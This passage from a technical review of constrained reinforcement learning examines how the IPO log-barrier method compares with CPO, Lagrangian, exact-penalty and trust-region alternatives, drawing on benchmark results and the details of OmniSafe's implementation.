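Liu and colleagues count this result in IPO's favour, and most people would prefer an agent that hits fewer bombs for a similar reward. But in a CMDP, reducing cost further below the limit doesn't make a policy better, so CPO's policy is just as acceptable by the standard that both methods are meant to meet. The barrier would produce this extra margin if avoiding bombs hardly reduced the number of apples collected, because it slightly rewards lower cost even below the limit.

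A designer who wants 0.25 bombs per play can set d to 0.25. In experiments by Achiam and colleagues, CPO held the cost in Point-Gather almost exactly at a limit of 0.1. The designer does not directly choose IPO's margin, but it may still be useful when cost estimates are noisy, much like the safety margin that Achiam and colleagues added to CPO.

### How fair was the comparison?

IPO's higher reward at the same limit is the stronger result because the barrier's bias cannot raise the best possible return, so the advantage must come from how training proceeds.

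One possible explanation for the difference between IPO's and CPO's results is PPO itself. Liu and colleagues gave PDO the PPO surrogate but left CPO on TRPO, so IPO and CPO differ in both their underlying algorithm and how they handle the constraint. They could have avoided this, since the 2019 paper they took HalfCheetah-Safe from had already used a PPO version of CPO.

The barrier could also have helped. Milosevic and colleagues argue that a policy that reaches the limit too early is more likely to get stuck at a poor local optimum, and a barrier keeps the policy away from the limit for longer. That would fit with CPO no longer improving once it met the limit. The experiments didn't include a version of CPO built on PPO, so they can't separate the two explanations.

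IPO and PDO use the same base algorithm in this comparison, but PDO's settings were poor on at least one task. Liu and colleagues searched a grid of values and still describe PDO's starting λ and learning rate on Point-Circle, both 0.01, as a bad choice. PDO's poor result there supports their point that it is hard to tune, but is weak evidence of how well a tuned Lagrangian method would do. PID control, which directly addresses the oscillation in Lagrangian methods, appeared only in 2020.

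The tasks are also few and small. Two are simple point-agent tasks and one is a grid. The tests of two limits, different settings and a looser limit all used Point-Gather. IPO achieved low costs here, but in a larger 2026 comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, its average cost ended above the limit on eight of nine tasks.

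## How has IPO fared as a baseline, and what have later methods changed?

The IPO that later papers test is usually the version in OmniSafe, which differs from the published algorithm in ways that affect its results. OmniSafe's code never computes the barrier itself. It computes the weight on cost that the barrier's slope would produce, and then runs PPO with a combined advantage:

1. Take the average cost per episode, J_C, from the training log and compute a penalty, κ/(d − J_C).
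2. If the penalty is negative or above a fixed cap, use the cap instead.
3. Give PPO the advantage (A − penalty × A_C)/(1 + penalty), where A is the reward advantage and A_C the cost advantage.

Here κ takes the place of 1/t, up to a constant factor, because the code leaves out the factor 1/(1 − γ) that converts cost advantages into discounted cost. With a limit of 25, the penalty changes like this (the values of κ and the cap in the last column are only for illustration):

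| Average cost | Penalty | With κ = 0.05 and a cap of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.1κ | 0.005 |
| 24 | κ | 0.05 |
| 24.9 | 10κ, or the cap if lower | 0.5 |
| 26 | The cap, because the formula gives −κ | 2 |

This fills two gaps in the published method. The cost advantages supply the missing gradient of J_C, and the cap makes the update push an infeasible policy toward lower cost. Dividing by 1 + penalty keeps the combined advantage from growing with the penalty. As the penalty rises, the update comes to reduce cost almost exclusively.

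However, the penalty depends only on the logged cost, so it stays the same while PPO takes its gradient steps on a batch, even if the policy nears the limit.

### How a capped penalty can leave the cost above the limit

Above the limit, the cap is a fixed penalty on each extra unit of cost, so it works only if it is larger than the return gained from that unit. For the delivery robot, that gain is 1, and a cap of 0.5 would let its cost rise to 4.

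A higher cap can also fail if the cost estimate is noisy. With a small κ, the penalty stays low until the estimate is very close to the limit, and any estimate above the limit sets the penalty to the cap. Noise can therefore switch the penalty between almost zero and the cap.

Suppose the cap is 2. An update without a penalty pushes the robot's cost up with a strength of 1, while an update with the capped penalty pushes it down with a strength of (2 − 1)/(1 + 2), or a third. These pushes balance when about three in four updates start from an estimate above the limit. Raising the cap to 10 lowers that share to 55%, still more than half. This simplified calculation shows how OmniSafe's version could end up slightly above the limit, whereas the published barrier's bias would leave part of the limit unused.

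### IPO in the 2026 comparison

Belouadah and colleagues provide the most detailed results. They used OmniSafe to compare their method, CSPO, with IPO and ten other baselines on nine simulated robot tasks from Safety Gymnasium. In five tasks a robot runs under a speed limit, and in the other four it moves towards goals or buttons while avoiding hazards. Every method trained for 10 million steps with five random seeds and a cost limit of 25. The table compares IPO with PPO-Lagrangian, the ordinary Lagrangian version of PPO. The figures are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the results, over the last 100 of 500 rounds of training.

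| Task | IPO return | IPO cost | PPO-Lagrangian return | PPO-Lagrangian cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,124 | 26.6 | 3,134 | 24.3 |
| Humanoid | 6,270 | 30.4 | 6,415 | 25.5 |
| HalfCheetah | 1,826 | 23.8 | 1,841 | 24.6 |
| Hopper | 186 | 27.1 | 607 | 22.6 |
| Swimmer | 45.3 | 25.6 | 64.3 | 30.5 |
| CarButton | 1.13 | 34.7 | 0.52 | 25.8 |
| CarGoal | 27.4 | 27.1 | 27.7 | 26.8 |
| PointButton | 7.92 | 28.6 | 9.05 | 24.1 |
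| PointGoal | 23.4 | 27.5 | 21.8 | 22.0 |

IPO exceeded the limit on eight of the nine tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian on four. PPO-Lagrangian had both a higher return and a lower cost than IPO on five tasks, while IPO did not achieve both on any task. In the 2019 experiments, IPO had generally done better than a primal-dual method that also used PPO's surrogate objective.

CPO stayed well within the limit on Ant (19.6) and Humanoid (18.3) but exceeded it on Hopper (28.1), CarButton (33.3), CarGoal (27.4) and PointGoal (26.9).

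Most of IPO's violations were small. On every task except Humanoid and CarButton, its cost was at most 15% above the limit. Its returns on CarGoal and PointGoal were close to CSPO's. Setting d slightly lower might have brought some of these policies within the real limit with little loss of return, but this comparison did not test that.

IPO failed more seriously on Hopper. Its return of 186 was about a ninth of CSPO's 1,692, and its cost was still too high. The uncertainty in IPO's return was only about 9, so it probably failed in much the same way across seeds. PPO-Lagrangian also did badly, but the uncertainty of about 475 in its return suggests some of its runs succeeded.

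The barrier's bias cannot explain these results, because it would leave the cost below 25. The cap and noisy cost estimates are more likely causes, though the experiments do not isolate either one.

### Did anyone tune IPO for these tasks?

IPO's inventors recommend searching for a suitable t on each task. Belouadah and colleagues used a single "penalty factor" of 10 for IPO on all nine tasks, but they do not say whether this is κ or the cap. If it is κ, the formula gives a penalty of 1 at a cost of 15 and 10 at a cost of 24, which should normally keep the cost well below 25 unless a low cap limited the penalty. The results are therefore easier to explain with a cap of 10 and a smaller κ.

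The other baselines also had fixed settings. PPO-Lagrangian used the same starting multiplier and learning rate for λ on every task, so its advantage over IPO did not come from tuning for each task. CSPO's main setting did differ between tasks, at 0.85 for running and 0.3 for navigation. The comparison is fair evidence of how OmniSafe's IPO performs with one setting, but weaker evidence of how well it could perform if tuned. Tuning it properly would mean choosing both κ and the cap, which makes it somewhat less simple than Liu and colleagues claimed when they described IPO as having a single parameter.

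The OmniSafe library includes IPO, but its developers provide no reference results for it, and their published benchmark page, *On-Policy Algorithms*, omits it. Among the better-known methods on that page, PPO-Lagrangian's average cost exceeded the cost limit of 25 on six of 14 tasks, and CPO's exceeded it on the eight navigation tasks.

Results for the same algorithm also vary widely between studies. On PointGoal, PPO-Lagrangian's return was 21.8 in the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues and 9.4 in one by Milosevic and colleagues. OmniSafe's figure is 13.0 on the easier of two versions of the task. All three used 10 million training steps and a constraint limit of 25. Small differences between IPO and another method in a single study are therefore weak evidence of which is better in general.

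Hazra, Dasgupta and Dey (2025) report a similar pattern in *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, using baselines adapted from OmniSafe. On the navigation tasks, IPO earned relatively high returns but failed to find a policy within the limit. On running tasks with a speed limit, its returns were poor, which they attribute to the sharp change in the gradient near the limit. Their results are only partly independent evidence, since both studies tested versions of the same code.

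Hazra and colleagues also write that IPO penalizes cost only after a violation. This is wrong, because a logarithmic barrier acts before the limit and is undefined beyond it. With a small κ, however, OmniSafe's version nearly fits their description, since its penalty is slight over most of the permitted range and jumps to the cap at the limit.

### CLARA: a rising t and a feasible start

CLARA, a 2021 method for mobile networks by IPO's inventors, was among the first revisions of IPO. It adds an initial phase that searches for a feasible policy. This phase reduces the first cost until it is within its limit, puts a barrier on it, and moves on to the next cost. The second phase maximizes reward with a barrier on every cost, and raises the barrier parameter t by a fixed factor each time the policy converges. The first phase allows CLARA to start from an infeasible policy, and the second makes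 the choice of t less important, although the designer still has to choose its starting value and the factor.

CLARA's theory uses TRPO's objective because, unlike PPO's, it comes with a proven lower bound on the return. For one limit, the proof implies that any update from a feasible policy that does not lower the barrier objective satisfies:

J_R(new) − J_R(old) ≥ −(1/t) log(new slack / old slack)

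If t = 20 and an update doubles the slack, the return can fall by at most 0.035. This bound guarantees an improvement only when the slack shrinks. It also does not cover the algorithm Liu and colleagues ran, because they replaced TRPO's objective with PPO's to reduce computation.

They tested CLARA on network slicing, which divides a network's capacity between services with different needs. In the simulation, a base station shares 100 megabits per second between video, voice calls and traffic that needs very low delay. The reward is total throughput, and the cost is the share of demand that a service's bandwidth can't meet. Dissatisfied users may leave, and the agent doesn't know in advance how they will behave. CLARA handles a separate limit on latency at every step with an extra neural-network layer, which replaces a forbidden allocation with the nearest permitted one.

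PPO earned slightly more reward than CLARA but violated the cumulative limit by a wide margin. The original IPO, with a fixed t, also violated it, while CLARA met it. CLARA also recovered from a starting policy that allocated bandwidth by current demand and violated the limit. These results support the revisions together, but they don't show how much the rising t contributed, because CLARA also added the first phase and the extra layer.

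### Penalties that work on both sides of the limit

P3O, the method of Zhang and colleagues, gives up the barrier. It maximizes:

L_CLIP − c × max(0, J_C − d)

The fixed penalties described earlier apply to all cost, but P3O penalizes only cost above the limit. This makes it an exact penalty, meaning that the penalized problem has the same solution as the constrained problem once the weight c is large enough. For the delivery robot, any c above 1 works, because return rises with cost up to 1 near-collision per shift and the penalty outweighs any gain beyond that. The penalty is also defined for infeasible policies, so training can start from one.

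The tradeoff is that P3O, unlike a barrier method, doesn't penalize the policy as it approaches the limit. The penalty has its full slope as soon as the policy reaches the limit, so a finite step can easily overshoot. The designer also has to choose c without knowing the smallest value that works, and Belouadah and colleagues warn that a large c can amplify errors in the gradient. Although P3O's penalty is exact in theory, P3O exceeded the limit on ten of 14 tasks in OmniSafe's benchmark, and its return was close to zero on the navigation tasks.

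Exterior Penalty Policy Optimization (EPO, 2024) comes from a group that includes Jiaxin Ding, one of IPO's inventors. Like P3O, it penalizes policies that exceed the limit, but a separate neural network adapts the penalty during training. In the comparison by Belouadah and colleagues, EPO stayed within the limit on eight of the nine tasks and exceeded it by only 0.2 on CarGoal. It was much more cautious than IPO, with a cost of about 14 or less on four of the running tasks. Its return was lower than IPO's on seven tasks, but on Hopper its return was 1,340, compared with 186 for IPO.

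Hazra and colleagues took a middle course with IP3O. Above the limit its penalty is the same as P3O's. Below the limit it gives a small incentive to reduce cost, which fades exponentially as the slack grows. The weight on cost is:

η × exp(−slack/α) below the limit, and η above it

They set η to 20 and used α = 0.5 for the running tasks. This avoids both the barrier's infinite slope and P3O's sudden change, but it brings back a bias. The delivery robot would settle where the weight equals 1, which requires a slack of 0.5 × log 20, or about 1.5. Its whole limit is only 1, so it would always take the quiet route and earn 6, compared with 6.95 under IPO with t = 20.

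A theorem in the IP3O paper states that the solution stays the same if η is at least as large as the correct multiplier. The robot's multiplier is 1, so the example meets this condition but contradicts the theorem. The paper's second theorem does allow for an error from the extra incentive. A slack of 1.5 would also matter much less under the limit of 25 that Hazra and colleagues used in their tests.

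CSPO keeps a Lagrange multiplier and adds a penalty when the policy breaks the limit. The penalty's weight grows with the violation and is smaller where the constraint cost responds strongly to changes in the policy, which reduces the risk of overcorrecting. The penalty disappears once the policy is feasible, so it adds no bias. In tests by Belouadah and colleagues, CSPO met the limit on all nine tasks. On PointGoal, it took about three rounds of training to recover from a violation, compared with seven for PPO-Lagrangian.

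### Barriers that limit the step

LB-SGD, by Usmanova and colleagues, keeps the barrier in the objective but limits each step to half of the remaining slack. This guards against overshooting but does not remove the barrier's bias.

C-TRPO, an earlier method by Milosevic and colleagues, moves the barrier out of the objective and into the trust region. Let u be the estimated slack after an update divided by the slack before it. C-TRPO maximizes the expected gain in reward subject to:

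D_KL + β (u − log u − 1) ≤ δ

D_KL measures the change in the policy, as in TRPO, and β sets the strength of the barrier. The term in brackets is zero if the cost stays the same and goes to infinity as the update comes close to using all the slack. If this term is capped at 0.193, for example, an update can use up to half the slack. Ignoring the D_KL term, a delivery robot that starts with no near-collisions and uses the full allowance each time would then move to 0.5, 0.75, 0.875 and so on, approaching the limit of 1.

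C-TRPO measures its barrier relative to the current slack, so the barrier moves back as the policy approaches the limit. The barrier slows that approach without changing which policy is best, which removes the bias that IPO's barrier creates. Like CPO, C-TRPO needs second derivatives and a separate recovery step for infeasible policies. In the nine-task comparison, C-TRPO met the limit on all five running tasks and on PointGoal, but exceeded it on the other three navigation tasks. On CarButton, its cost of 34.8 was almost the same as IPO's.

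Milosevic and colleagues then developed C3PO, a simpler version for PPO. It applies an exact penalty when an update would use more than a fraction w of the slack. They set w to 0.05, so the delivery robot could use 5% of its remaining slack per update without a penalty. At that rate, it would need about 45 updates to go from 0 to 0.9 near-collisions per shift. If the policy is already over the limit, the penalty is the same as P3O's. C3PO therefore needs neither second derivatives nor a separate recovery step.

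In the C3PO paper's tests on eight tasks, C3PO's average cost was within the limit of 25 on six. It exceeded the limit on CarButton (53.4) and PointGoal (37.9), by more than CPO did on both tasks. On Humanoid, its cost was only 1.2, and it earned a lower return than CPO, C-TRPO and both Lagrangian methods. Removing the bias from the mathematical problem therefore did not ensure that the policy's cost would rise to the limit, or stay below it, within 10 million training steps.
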